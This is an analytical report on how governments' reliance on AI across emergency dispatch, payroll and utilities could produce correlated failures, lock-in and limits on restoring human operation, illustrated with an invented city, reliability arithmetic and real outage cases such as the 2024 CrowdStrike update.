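# AI dependence across critical public services and the limits of restoring human operation

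## What the concern is and the terms it needs

Governments are bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into services that people cannot do without for long, such as emergency dispatch, public payroll and water supply. They mostly make these decisions one service at a time. The concern is that the decisions may together create a weakness nobody chose, in which several services stop at once, cannot run without AI, and need more skilled people to restore them than the state has.

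An invented city shows how this could happen. Its dispatch centre cannot fill its night shifts, so it buys a system that answers emergency calls, sorts them by urgency and proposes which ambulance to send. Its payroll office pays 30,000 teachers, nurses and police officers under rules so complicated that clerks make mistakes every month, so it uses an AI system that makes fewer. Its water utility wants to spend less on electricity, so it uses software that sets the pump speeds better than the duty operators did. Each purchase is sensible, and the departments buy from different vendors. But every vendor has built its product on the same developer's AI model, which runs in the same company's data centres, and no official decided that the city should depend on that developer. Each department's risk list includes "vendor outage", but nobody has written down what happens if all the departments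 lose their systems at the same time.

### Five claims

The worry about this city breaks into five claims, and each can be true or false:

1. Public services come to depend on AI.
2. Their failures are correlated.
3. The dependence is hard to reverse.
4. Restoring human operation draws on a limited common pool of people, equipment and authority.
5. A large enough joint failure exhausts that pool.

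The later claims do not follow from the earlier ones. The city could depend heavily on AI and still have its services fail on different days, if the vendors used different models in different data centres. Failures could coincide every few months and do little lasting harm, if each department could go back to its old way of working within the hour. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) discusses far larger catastrophes than the failure of a city's services, but its rule that evidence for one step does not establish the whole route applies here too. Several claims can also be likely individually but unlikely to all be true. If each of the five claims had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it (a figure picked only for the arithmetic), the chance that all five hold would be about 33 per cent.

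**Dependence.** A *critical public service* is one whose loss for hours or days endangers life, income or public order. How soon the harm follows varies by service. An outage at a dispatch centre can lead to a death within minutes, while a water utility with full tanks may have a day and a payroll office has until payday. Dependence on AI is *load-bearing* if the service would fall below an acceptable level without the AI, and *assistive* otherwise. The same software can be either, depending on how much of the work staff can still do themselves. If call-takers sort every call and the AI only drafts their notes, an outage is an inconvenience. If the centre then lets a third of its call-takers go, the AI may become load-bearing because too few people remain to handle the calls. *Cumulative dependence* is the combined reliance of many services on AI, including whatever they share. In the invented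 city, the dispatch, payroll and water systems all rely on one developer, which an audit of any single department could easily miss.

Failures are **correlated** when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. This can result from a *common-cause failure*, in which a single fault stops several services, as when a faulty update from the developer takes down both dispatch and payroll. It can also result from a *cascade*, in which one service fails because it depends on another that has failed, as when the water utility loses pressure and the dispatch centre's cooling system stops. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that correlation by itself does not demonstrate a cascade. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, since a second supplier would help with the faulty update but not with the loss of cooling.

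Correlation deserves its own claim because it can make services fail together more often without changing their average losses. Suppose the AI in each of three services is down on one day in a hundred. If the outages are independent, all three coincide on one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years. If every outage comes from the same supplier, they coincide on one day in a hundred, or three or four times a year. In both cases, the services lose a combined total of about eleven days a year. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that average losses add up whether or not the failures are independent, but dependence between failures can change the chance of severe losses at the same time. The sum does change if one failure makes another worse. A department that watches only its own average will not detect the risk of simultaneous failures.

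*Lock-in* occurs when leaving a system or supplier becomes too difficult or expensive to be practical. The payroll office reaches it when the only complete and current version of the pay rules is inside the vendor's product. Losing skills can also cause lock-in. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) simulated people working with a highly capable AI. Human skill settled at 0.127 on a scale up to 1 when the AI never failed, but at 0.346 when it was unavailable a quarter of the time, because people kept getting practice. This result comes from a simulation, not a real office, but it suggests that a very reliable system could be harder to leave than a less reliable one.

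**The common pool** is the help that failed services compete for. It consists of engineers who can rebuild software and network connections, the vendor's own support staff, spare radios and generators, and the few officials who can authorise overtime or suspend a rule. Much of the help a failed service needs is outside this pool because it is specific to that service. For example, neither a retired dispatcher nor a payroll clerk can run a pumping station. People also can't help if nobody is able to call them up. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a society may keep its equipment and expertise and still lose the ability to get them where they are needed.

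**Exhaustion.** A *manual fallback* is the people, procedures, records and equipment with which a service runs without its automated system. For dispatch, that might mean call-takers, paper cards, a printed street index and radios. Its *endurance* is how long it can maintain an acceptable level of service before staff or stocks run out or backlogs grow too large. A payroll office, for example, can pay everybody last month's amount once, perhaps twice, before unpaid new starters and overpaid leavers accumulate faster than clerks can correct the errors. *Restoration capacity* is the amount of repair and substitute work a state can do per day with the skilled people, equipment and authority it has.

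In these terms, the pool of engineers is exhausted when the wait for help is longer than the fallbacks can last. Suppose a state has 40 engineers who can rebuild a water utility's controls so that it runs permanently without AI, and each utility takes 20 engineer-days. Restoration capacity is then two utilities a day. Until the engineers arrive, operators drive from valve to valve, which they can keep up for five days. If six utilities lose their AI at once, the engineers restore them all by the end of the third day. If thirty do, the engineers restore ten in time, and operators at the other twenty have to stop before help arrives. Whether the pool would ever be exhausted depends on quantities that can be measured.

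### How a service loses its AI

An *outage* is the clearest case. When dispatch screens go blank, everybody notices, and the shift supervisor gets out the paper cards. The staff can reasonably expect to put the cards away, often within hours.

In a *silent failure*, the system keeps running but gives wrong results, so nobody switches to the fallback. For example, a payroll system might misread one allowance and underpay 4,000 nurses by a small amount for five months. The office may have trained clerks and up-to-date records to fall back on, but they do not help until somebody notices the error. Turning the system off then prevents further errors but does not fix the earlier ones. The clerks must correct five months of payments while also working out whether last night's run was right.

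*Deliberate withdrawal* means that somebody decides to end the use of the AI. The state may bar a supplier on security grounds, or the supplier may close a product or refuse a customer. There will often be some notice, but the old system does not come back, so the fallback has to last until a replacement is ready. Operators at the water utility can cover for missing software over a long weekend, but they may be unable to do it for the year or more that a replacement could take. A utility that has practised only for outages has tested how quickly its staff can take over, but has learned little about how long they could go on.

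### What "restoring human control" can mean

People who want governments to be able to restore human control may mean that a public service works again, that people run it, or that people can decide how it runs. A government can achieve one of these without the others.

Suppose the city's payroll system fails two days before payday. The developer repairs its model overnight and the wages arrive on time. The service works again, though no clerk did any of the work and perhaps no clerk could have. Now suppose the developer cannot repair it, and clerks take over with spreadsheets but pay 6,000 employees the wrong amount. People are running payroll, but the service hardly works. Neither case means that anyone can decide how payroll runs. If the city council votes to pay the lowest earners first, and only the vendor knows how to change the order of payment, the vote has no effect. But a council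 can decide how payroll runs even while the AI does every calculation, if it has staff who understand the rules and a contract that lets them change the rules.

The power to decide is the easiest to overestimate, because it looks intact on paper. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organisation that keeps its legal authority over a system, and physical access to it, but finds it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. *SoK* (2026), a survey of advanced AI in critical infrastructure (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review common in computer security), treats control as a factual question of whether a human, an AI or an attacker has effective control over outcomes, in normal operation and under stress. The answer may differ between those two conditions.

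*State capacity* is a state's ability to carry out its decisions. A city has this capacity in payroll if its council can order manual payroll and its clerks can then deliver it. *The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of power. Despotic power is the range of actions rulers can take without negotiating with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out political decisions across the whole territory. Mann's illustration is the Red Queen, who can have anyone nearby beheaded but has trouble reaching people out of her sight. A government that can order an AI system shut off but cannot then pay its nurses is in much the same position.

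Mann's examples of modern infrastructural power are taxing income at source, storing and recalling information about everyone, and providing most people's subsistence through state jobs, pensions and family allowances. Much of this work is payroll and record-keeping.

Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, start from Mann and caution that measuring state capacity by its effects risks confusing a state that chose not to act with one that could not. The same problem arises with lock-in, because a city that keeps its AI supplier because it likes the service looks, from outside, like a city that has no way to leave. Hanson and Sigman also list what effective administration requires: capable officials, technical competence, data collection and record-keeping, monitoring and coordination, and reach across the territory. AI could plausibly improve several of these in normal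 operation while reducing restoration capacity, if the people who used to do the work retire and nobody replaces them. Their index of state capacity covers 1960 to 2015, which is too early to show whether this has happened.

### Where the concern comes from

Much of the thinking began with the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. That year the sociologist Charles Perrow took on a position paper about the accident, and in 1984 he published *Normal Accidents*, which argues that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. He named two properties that make a system liable to such accidents. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines *interactive complexity* as the potential for parts to interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or immediately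 understand. *Tight coupling* means that a change in one part rapidly affects the others. A tightly coupled process must also finish within a certain period once it has started. An ambulance call has this kind of time limit, but payroll mostly doesn't until the day before payday.

In *Getting to Catastrophe*, a later account of his term "normal accident", Perrow (2012) reserves it for cases where everyone tries very hard to play safe and two or more failures still interact unexpectedly and bring the system down. He excludes both Chernobyl and Fukushima, which he blames on management. The owner of the Fukushima plant eventually admitted that it had known of the earthquake and tsunami danger and ignored it. By the same test, if officials in the invented city had a warning about the shared developer and did not act on it, the resulting failure would be due to bad management and could have been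 prevented.

Researchers disagree about whether design can prevent such accidents. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argued that extra warnings and safeguards add complexity and so may create new kinds of accident. This might happen in a dispatch centre that installs a second AI model as a backup, along with software that decides when to switch. Dulac and colleagues accept the point about backups but think his conclusion is too pessimistic, since engineers can also remove hazards, simplify designs and loosen the links between parts. They argue that air traffic control is as safe as it is because its designers divided it into separate sectors with limited, controlled handovers. Their argument seems stronger for public services, because dispatch, payroll and water did not share a model before and the work does not require them to. Perrow also recommended building systems from modules, so that a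 failure in one stays there. The obstacle is that tightly coupled systems often do more, and do it more efficiently. Dulac and colleagues note that designers choose them for this reason, which is roughly why the city bought its AI.

The field of infrastructure protection brought a national perspective to the concern. *Critical Foundations* (1997), the report of the US President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection, described the nation's infrastructures as its life support systems. *Critical Infrastructure*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that people then worried that power, finance, transport and communications, once fairly independent, had become linked and automated, so a fault that would earlier have stayed local could cause widespread disruption. The Commission found steadily increasing vulnerabilities but no threat that justified fear of an imminent national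 crisis. A sceptic can fairly point out that this warning is almost thirty years old and concerned ordinary computers.

Recent writers on AI risk also suspect that AI systems may be more alike than their labels suggest. In the forum post *AI in Government*, prue (2025) argues that a handful of developers use similar designs and overlapping training data, so one flaw could appear in several government systems that look independent. The post also says that most of these systems run on one company's chips. It offers an argument and some anecdotes about chatbots, but no data on public services. Other writers extend the worry to *gradual disempowerment*, the idea that people could lose their say over institutions bit by bit as they delegate more of the work, but this requires premises well beyond the five claims. It is also unsettled whether AI makes shared failures worse or better. *SoK* lists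 among its research questions when AI amplifies a spreading failure rather than dampening it. Dampening is a real possibility, since software that spots a burst water main an hour early leaves repair crews with less to do.

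## How far dispatch, payroll and utilities rely on AI today

The other four claims matter only if public services depend on AI. Adoption figures can't establish this because they count uses that merely assist staff together with uses the service can't run without. A more useful test is to imagine switching the AI off for an hour, a day and a month, and to ask each time who would do the work and whether the service would stay acceptable.

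What a service needs to keep running without AI depends on how long the outage lasts. In the first hour, only the people already in the building can help. Over a day, managers have to fill the next shifts, probably with overtime. Few people will work overtime for a whole month, so by then the service depends on how many trained staff it employs and whether its written procedures still match the work. Because a service can manage without an AI system for an hour but not for a month, it is worth recording when it can no longer do without the system, as well as whether that happens. Managers also need to decide in advance what level of service is acceptable, because after an outage they may be tempted to accept whatever happened.

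### Emergency dispatch

AI has spread quickly through American 911 emergency call centres. In 2024, fewer than a dozen localities in seven states were using or testing it, according to a report by the news service Stateline, relayed by the National Criminal Justice Association (NCJA). A survey of 740 emergency communications professionals, reported in December 2026, found that 42 per cent of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI (Carey 2026, *Survey*). "Evaluating" may mean little more than watching a vendor's demonstration, so the share using AI was at most 42 per cent and could be much lower.

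Other counts differ widely. Intrado (2026), which sells 911 technology, said in June that nearly half of 911 professionals were already using AI. Three months earlier, the head of Hyper, another vendor, had said that only a tiny percentage of dispatch centres in the United States and Canada were using it. The most likely explanation is that they were counting different things, since "using AI" can describe both a dispatcher who uses a translation tool and a centre where AI answers the phone.

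Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* reports 2025 survey results on how dispatch centres use AI. Among centres that had already adopted it, one in four used it for live transcription and 19 per cent for translation, while 10 per cent were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants. If transcription stops, call-takers can type their own notes, but translation is harder to replace. A centre that has dropped its telephone interpreters because the AI covers 30 languages would fail some callers within minutes of an outage, even though its average performance would hardly change.

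Most of the AI that talks to callers works on the non-emergency line, which people ring about things like a barking dog or a permit. In most centres, 911 dispatchers answer that line too. Only around 6 per cent of centres had dedicated non-emergency call-takers in an informal survey by the vendor Prepared by Axon, published on the trade site Police1. So when the AI stops working, its calls usually go back to the 911 dispatchers.

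How much work that means varies a lot from place to place. The police department in Sparks, Nevada, runs its dispatch centre at minimum staffing, and each dispatcher works a radio channel while answering the phone. Police1 reported, in a series with a commercial sponsor, that the centre's AI assistant handled 25 per cent of non-emergency calls in its first two weeks, about 1,500 calls and 50 hours of talk. (The department's totals for 2025 imply about 4,400 non-emergency calls a fortnight, of which 1,500 would be a third, so either the fortnight was busy or the two counts differ.) Without the assistant, dispatchers would have to find about three and a half hours a day, or roughly 107 hours a month, which is less than one full-time job. The figure could be somewhat higher if the 25 per cent leaves out calls that the assistant only transferred. The calls also come in surges, and a dispatcher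 already working a radio channel may be unable to take even a few more.

San Diego County's sheriff started a similar system in March 2026. The AI answers the non-emergency line and routes each call to the right office if it can (Figueroa, 2026, *Calif. sheriff’s department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*). Calls that it can't route wait in a queue for a dispatcher. In the first week it diverted almost 20 per cent of non-emergency calls. The sheriff's office receives nearly 400,000 of those a year and more than 300,000 calls to 911, so losing the AI would raise the dispatchers' load from about 1,700 calls a day to about 1,900. On one Tuesday after the launch, callers in the queue waited 128 seconds on average, compared with 211 seconds on the same day a year earlier. One Tuesday is weak evidence, but it suggests that an outage would add less than a minute and a half to the average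 wait on the non-emergency line.

Snohomish County, near Seattle, would find it harder to go back. KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls* reports that the county's assistant, Ava, had taken more than 220,000 non-emergency calls since 2024, or very roughly 500 a day. FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI* describes a reporter's test call that lasted about three minutes. At that length, 500 calls would take 25 hours a day, enough to keep three dispatchers talking for full eight-hour shifts without a break. Not all of this would be new work, because Ava already leaves some calls for a dispatcher to review. But callers could wait 10 to 15 minutes before Ava was introduced, and the county's non-emergency calls have risen by 90 per cent in five years. Returning to the old staffing would therefore not restore even the old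 service, which shows that a service can come to depend on AI even if nobody loses a job.

A slow non-emergency line can also lead people to call 911 instead. Max Keenan, whose company Aurelian makes Ava, told FOX 13 Seattle that the idea came from a hair salon owner who gave up waiting on the non-emergency line and dialled 911. If many callers did the same during an outage, complaints about parked cars would be in the same queue as reports of heart attacks. This is a single anecdote, and Keenan sells a product meant to solve the problem, but the effect is plausible. A centre could check for it by counting trivial 911 calls on days when its non-emergency line is slow.

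People still answer the 911 calls in all these places. In Sparks, the assistant covers only the non-emergency number and passes urgent calls to a dispatcher. In Colorado Springs, the local television station KOAA reported, an AI agent now answers the non-emergency calls, which make up more than half of the centre's total. AI also transcribes, translates and summarises 911 calls there. Snohomish County is testing a second assistant, Cora, which shows dispatchers reference notes they would otherwise look up in a folder or binder. If someone keeps the binder up to date, losing Cora for a month should be no more than an inconvenience.

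Seattle has gone further, since AI there affects who gets an ambulance. The fire department has used it on live 911 medical calls since 2023, and it prompts dispatchers to send some callers with lower-level medical problems to a nurse line, according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). The dispatcher still makes the decision. By November 2026, experts were calling on the city to suspend the system until it had completed a public evaluation, FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reported. A suspension would put the month-long test into practice. Dispatchers would have to identify callers for the nurse line themselves or send more ambulances, and whether ambulances ran short would depend on how many callers the prompts had been diverting. The city may not know this number. *Seattle Uses AI To Triage, Divert 911 Calls Without Disclosure* (2026), a Crooks and Liars blog post relaying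 Seattle Times reporting, said that fire officials couldn't explain how they measured the technology's success.

Imagining the AI switched off reveals little about silent failures. In Craighead County, Arkansas, an AI agent cut dispatchers' non-emergency load by 56 per cent, but early on it told some people reporting car crashes to file a report online, even though the county sends an officer to every crash. Taylor's *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%* describes how dispatchers report such errors to administrators, who fix them or pass them to the programmer. This works only while there are experienced dispatchers to notice the errors.

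### Too few dispatchers

Emergency call centres buy AI in large part because they are short of dispatchers, and the same shortage limits what they can do without it. In a 2023 survey with 841 responses, 82 per cent of centres reported being understaffed, according to the U.S. Fire Administration's *New Survey of Emergency Communications Center Personnel Offers Insight* (2023). Two years later, burnout had overtaken staff shortages as the top concern in the same annual survey, according to NENA's *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025), though this may only mean that the remaining staff were covering the vacant posts. When San Diego County switched on its AI, about 15 per cent of its dispatcher posts (17 of 115) were open.

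The county plans to use 10 of those vacancies for people who will answer non-emergency calls from home, with lower pay and shorter training than 911 dispatchers. Its communications coordinator told Figueroa that he expects this to raise the share of non-emergency calls diverted from dispatchers to nearly half. The new team could take over much of the AI's work in an outage, so the department is adding AI and a human fallback at roughly the same time. But staff trained only for non-emergency calls can't relieve a 911 dispatcher who has worked three double shifts.

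AI use does not always come with a shrinking workforce. The centre for the Salt Lake Valley in Utah, which takes about 600,000 non-emergency calls a year, had added more posts in two years than ever before in its history, its director told FOX 13 Now (*New AI system to field non-emergency calls in the Salt Lake Valley*). Twenty-four of Utah's 28 emergency call centres already use the technology, which shows how far local adoption can exceed the national figures.

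Staffing is harder to predict after several years in which the AI works well. AI reduced non-emergency calls by 36 per cent on average in Monterey County, California, according to NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. A manager there who wanted to fill a vacancy would have to explain to the budget office why the centre still needed people for calls that no longer reached them. Having staff in case the AI stops is a good reason, but the post would have to compete for funding with other needs, such as road resurfacing.

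### Payroll

Payroll offices couldn't operate without software long before it included AI. Clerks can't calculate 30,000 wages by hand for long, and Phoenix, the Canadian federal pay system whose failures led the government to seek a replacement, was ordinary rule-based software. A fair test of AI dependence therefore switches off only the AI and leaves the rest of the pay system running.

Measuring how far dispatch, payroll and utilities rely on AI requires knowing which of their software counts as AI. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* distinguishes two kinds of software. Rule-based systems follow "if-then" instructions that people have written, such as paying nurses 1.25 times their hourly rate after midnight. Machine learning finds patterns in past data and uses them to make predictions. A program that flags a nurse's payslip because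 it looks unlike those of similar nurses probably uses machine learning. Some people argue that rule-based systems, including the software "bots" that repeat a clerk's keystrokes, shouldn't count as AI. But vendors have a commercial incentive to use the term, so a product sold as "AI payroll" may contain no machine learning.

In the invented city, how far payroll relies on AI would depend on which job the payroll office had given it. Suppose the AI only checks finished payslips and flags 600 a month for clerks to examine. Losing it for an hour or a day matters only if it happens just before the payment file goes to the bank. If it is lost for a month, some wrong payments get through and clerks have to correct them afterwards. Wages still arrive and most are right, so the AI is assistive.

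If an AI reads 900 paper forms from employees each month, and a clerk would need ten minutes to type in each one, doing the work by hand would take 150 hours a month, or about one full-time clerk. An office that has kept a spare clerk can do this indefinitely. Otherwise, a backlog will build up, and the first people to suffer will be new employees whose details aren't in the system by payday.

The third possibility is the lock-in described earlier, in which only the vendor's AI holds the current pay rules. Without it, the office can do little more than repeat last month's pay, so it needs the AI from the next payday onward. From outside, this office looks the same as one that uses AI only for checking. An auditor could tell them apart by disabling the AI on a copy of the system and trying to run last month's payroll.

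### Power and water

Utilities, too, relied on automation before machine learning arrived. Relays disconnect a faulty power line in a fraction of a second, faster than any person could, and a simple controller starts a pump when the water in a tank drops below a set level. A utility can depend completely on equipment like this without depending on AI.

AI could do four different jobs in a control room: forecasting, fault detection, advice and *closed-loop control*, in which the software changes settings without anyone approving each change. A forecasting system might predict tomorrow's demand for water or electricity. If it fails for an hour, operators can keep using the last forecast. After a day, they can start from demand on the same day last week and adjust for the weather. Their estimates will be worse, so they will keep more generators on standby or more water in the tanks, which costs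 money over a month. A fault detector might pick up an unusual vibration in a pump. If the detector stops working, maintenance crews go back to finding faults on their rounds or when something breaks, and nobody is likely to notice the difference on the first day.

When software is used for advice, it recommends an action, such as closing a valve, and an operator accepts or rejects it. Whether operators could manage without the recommendations depends on how often they still work out the answer for themselves. Observing them in the hour after a water main bursts would be a much better test of this than observing them on a quiet night.

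A utility can use AI for closed-loop control without depending on it deeply, provided the equipment keeps working when the AI's instructions stop. If the invented city's pumps return to fixed speeds, the utility pays more for electricity but the water keeps flowing, so the AI is assistive even though nobody was supervising each decision. But if the utility has removed the old controls, the AI may be load-bearing within the hour.

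AI can also make a utility more dependent in a less visible way, by leading it to reduce its safety margins. Suppose a water utility used to keep twelve hours of water in its tanks, but now keeps four because its AI forecasts demand so accurately. This saves money and doesn't affect service on a normal day. But if the AI fails, operators have four hours to take over instead of twelve, even if their numbers and skills haven't changed. The utility now depends much more on the forecasting tool, although the tool doesn't control any pumps. The same could happen on a power grid that keeps less generation on standby because its forecasts have improved. An audit that covered only the AI's decisions would miss this, so auditors should also check which reserves the utility has reduced since it adopted the AI.

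### Government administration

The US Department of Energy may depend heavily on AI for information about incidents around its sites, including those of the agency responsible for nuclear weapons. It has used a tool from the company Dataminr for this purpose since January 2025. The department's public list of its AI uses, quoted in FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI* (2026), describes the AI as working "in place of a large team that would be required for coding and development".

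The entry's phrase "would be required" suggests that the large team, which would have developed software, never existed. The entry doesn't say that the department cut emergency staff. Stephen Weymouth, a Georgetown University professor whom FedScoop consulted, read the tool as a substitute for federal employees "building and staffing a comparable in-house system". If the tool went down for an hour or a day, duty officers would presumably learn of incidents from telephone calls and the news, perhaps later than they would like. Without the large team, the department probably couldn't build its own version within a month. It could well continue its emergency work but still depend on a vendor for the tool. The department gave no information about how it manages the tool's risks and didn't answer FedScoop's request for comment.

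In the OECD's 2023 index of digital government, 70 per cent of countries had used AI to improve internal processes, and 33 per cent had used it to improve how they design and carry out policy. These figures show how widespread AI is in government generally but not how much depends on it, since a country could presumably qualify with a few small projects. The OECD judged that AI had not yet transformed government and that governments were behind the private sector in using it. The figures are a poor guide to late 2026, because three years is a long time in this field.

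### Which uses are load-bearing

| Use of AI | Who does the work when it is off | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing 911 calls and prompting dispatchers with notes | The same call-taker, with a keyboard and a binder | Assistive |
| Translating 911 calls | Telephone interpreters, if the centre still has them | Load-bearing within minutes for some callers if it doesn't |
| Non-emergency line, Sparks and San Diego County | 911 dispatchers | Assistive on early figures, with little slack in Sparks |
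| Non-emergency line, Snohomish County | 911 dispatchers | Probably load-bearing within a day, if waits above ten minutes are unacceptable |
| Nurse-line prompts, Seattle | The same dispatcher, unaided | Unknown without the number of callers diverted |
| Checking payslips | Clerks, after payday | Assistive |
| Interpreting pay rules that no other system holds | Nobody | Load-bearing from the next payday |
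| Forecasting and fault detection at a utility | Operators and maintenance crews | Assistive while reserves stay as they were |
| Closed-loop control at a utility | Simpler controllers, or operators | Depends on whether the old controls still work |
| Incident alerts, US Department of Energy | Duty officers | Probably assistive |

The payroll and utility rows describe types of use, and a real office or control room could fit any of them. The dispatch rows are based on actual deployments, but they still rely on calculations from call counts, which can't show how well tired dispatchers would cope. Sparks plans to track whether its assistant routes calls correctly and how long callers wait. Those measures will show how well the centre performs with the AI, but not how well it would perform without it.

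The other half would be easy to get. Based on the early figures, switching off the Sparks assistant for an average hour would add about nine minutes of talking in total, shared among the dispatchers. In Snohomish County it would add about an hour, so the centre could bring in one more dispatcher for the trial and then repeat it without them.

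## How one fault can stop several services

Switching off a dispatch centre's AI for an hour shows how much the centre depends on it, but not whether payroll and the water utility would lose their AI at the same time. That could happen if the services share something that fails (a common-cause failure), or if one service fails and others need it to operate (a cascade). The best-documented examples of both are failures of ordinary software or electricity in which AI played little or no part. They are still relevant because AI products run on the same data centres, networks and login systems as ordinary software.

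### What services share

One fault can stop several services when they share a building or a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing over the internet. A fire at a South Korean data centre in September 2025 took hundreds of government systems offline. When Microsoft's cloud, Azure, failed in October 2025, New Zealand's fire service, health agency and immigration agency all reported problems on the same morning, according to RNZ (2025). CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* explains that the trigger was a faulty configuration that a software defect had let through.

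A fault in a shared login system can have the same effect. On 31 August 2026, a configuration problem in the system that checks Microsoft users' identities disrupted email, then video calls, file storage and security software. According to Messageware (2026), a software vendor, full recovery took roughly 48 hours. Network faults are often shorter. Missouri S&T's *Microsoft 365 services degraded* (2026) reproduces a Microsoft notice about a 27-minute outage in April, which began after an outside network company changed how it routed traffic.

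The shared part is hard to spot when it belongs to a supplier's supplier. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) describes how Google Cloud copied a faulty policy update around the world within seconds in June 2025. Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, kept some of its data in outside storage that failed during Google's incident. Several Cloudflare products, including its AI service, then failed for almost two and a half hours. A customer who had bought from both companies for safety would still have been exposed to the same fault through both.

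A few companies own much of this infrastructure. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 63 per cent of the world cloud market in 2025, up from 58 per cent in 2020, according to industry figures cited in *The State as Tenant*, a student essay (Commuri, 2026). Commuri links this increase to a near doubling of significant outage hours over the same period. That both rose together is weak evidence that concentration caused the extra outage hours, especially as customers were also moving more work to the cloud.

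Market share is also a poor measure of how much one government's services rely on the same suppliers. Suppose the three companies held 30, 20 and 13 per cent of the market, and each service chose its supplier independently. Any two services would then share one of these three suppliers about 15 per cent of the time. But if a government buys email and logins for every department from one company, every department depends on that company for both, whatever its share of the world market.

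Concentration is greater still among the companies that supply AI developers. *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry* (Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio, 2025) reports that Nvidia has 86 per cent of the market for AI chips and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has 70 per cent of the most advanced chipmaking. The paper's index of the industry's vulnerability, which combines computing, data, talent, capital and energy, came to 0.82 on a scale up to 1. The index covers the production of models, not their day-to-day use. If Nvidia stopped shipping chips, a dispatch centre's AI would still answer calls the next day, though its vendor might later struggle to add capacity.

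### Why separate reviews miss the risk

Two backup pumps that each fail one time in a hundred would both fail only one time in ten thousand if their failures were independent, but a single flood or botched repair can disable both. Reliability engineers account for such shared causes with the *beta-factor model*, which Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s. The model treats a fraction of each component's failures, called beta (β), as having a cause that disables every component at once, and the rest as independent.

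Suppose that dispatch, payroll and water are each down with probability q on any given day. The probability that all three are down is approximately

βq + ((1 − β)q)³

The first term is the chance of the shared cause, and the second is the chance that three separate causes occur on the same day. If each service is down on 1 per cent of days and there is no shared cause, the result is one day in a million, as before. If 10 per cent of each service's failures come from a shared cause, the result is 0.001 plus less than a millionth, or about once in 2.7 years, which is a thousand times more often. Even with a shared fraction of 1 per cent, all three services would fail together about once in 27 years.

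The expected number of failures is the same in every version, so reviewing the services one at a time won't reveal the shared cause. If we counted days with at least one service down, the city with the shared cause would even look slightly better. It has about 10.1 such days a year because its failures bunch together, compared with 10.8 in the city where failures are independent.

To see the difference, somebody has to compare the three outage logs, possibly over several years. If joint failures happen every 2.7 years on average, there is about a 70 per cent chance that a single year's logs will contain none. It is quicker to trace what each service depends on and check for anything that at least two of them share.

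The 10 per cent figure is an assumption. Engineers commonly use values between 1 and 10 per cent for duplicated safety equipment in industrial plants, but public services aren't duplicates of one another, so those values may not apply to them. Another assumption in the model is that a shared cause stops every service it affects, so thirty services would fail together as often as three. This is too pessimistic if some of them can work around the fault.

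### The CrowdStrike update

A software update in July 2024 came close to what the model assumes. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system. On 19 July it sent its customers a faulty file, and computers that loaded it crashed, then usually crashed again when they restarted. The file disabled an estimated 8.5 million machines, a figure that Commuri also cites. This was less than 1 per cent of Windows computers, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and emergency services, which had bought the software because they needed to be secure.

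The fault also affected 911 centres. Alaska's state troopers warned that many emergency and non-emergency lines across the state weren't working properly. Police in Phoenix, Arizona, lost their computerised dispatch system and dispatched officers manually. The two places are thousands of kilometres apart and didn't rely on each other's services, so this was a common-cause failure rather than a cascade from one to the other.

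CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that hadn't yet loaded it, but most of the others couldn't stay running long enough to receive a repair over the network. A technician usually had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the file, and encrypted machines also required a long recovery key. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million machines would need about 2.1 million hours of work. Sending a bad file to more machines takes almost no extra work, but the work of repairing them by hand grows with their number.

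### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

Microsoft 365, the company's package of email, meeting and document software, failed for almost 24 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026. The fault was in its gateways, the servers that pass users' traffic to the right service. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports the explanation given by Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna. In July, the company installed a fix with a hidden defect, which caused no visible harm for more than three months. About 15 hours before the outage, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, the meeting software, onto the gateway that also handled email. Nearly 14 per cent of that gateway's servers were out of service for an unrelated reason.

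With 14 per cent of the servers missing, each of the others had to carry about 16 per cent more traffic. Microsoft said it had enough spare capacity for this. But the Teams traffic and the daily American peak added further load, which triggered the defect. As servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to the remaining servers, which made those more likely to fail. If half the servers are down, each of the others must carry twice its normal load.

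More than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive within two hours. ITPro's account implies that this figure covers the whole fleet, while El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) applies it to North America. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, a safeguard that should have confined the problem to one part of the network failed for a separate reason.

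The failure cascaded from server to server inside Microsoft, but its customers experienced a common-cause failure. Moving Teams traffic to another gateway was a precaution against outages, which lends some support to Perrow's argument that safeguards can create new kinds of accident. Microsoft found no sign of a cyberattack and ruled out AI tools as a cause.

Repair was slow because engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the fix, restart it again and return it to use. Servers that came back also failed again under the traffic that had built up. HeadTopics' *Microsoft outage lasting 18 hours disrupts millions* reported that Australia's government invoked a clause in its agreement with Microsoft that required the company to prioritise the country's recovery. Such a clause helps less if many governments have one.

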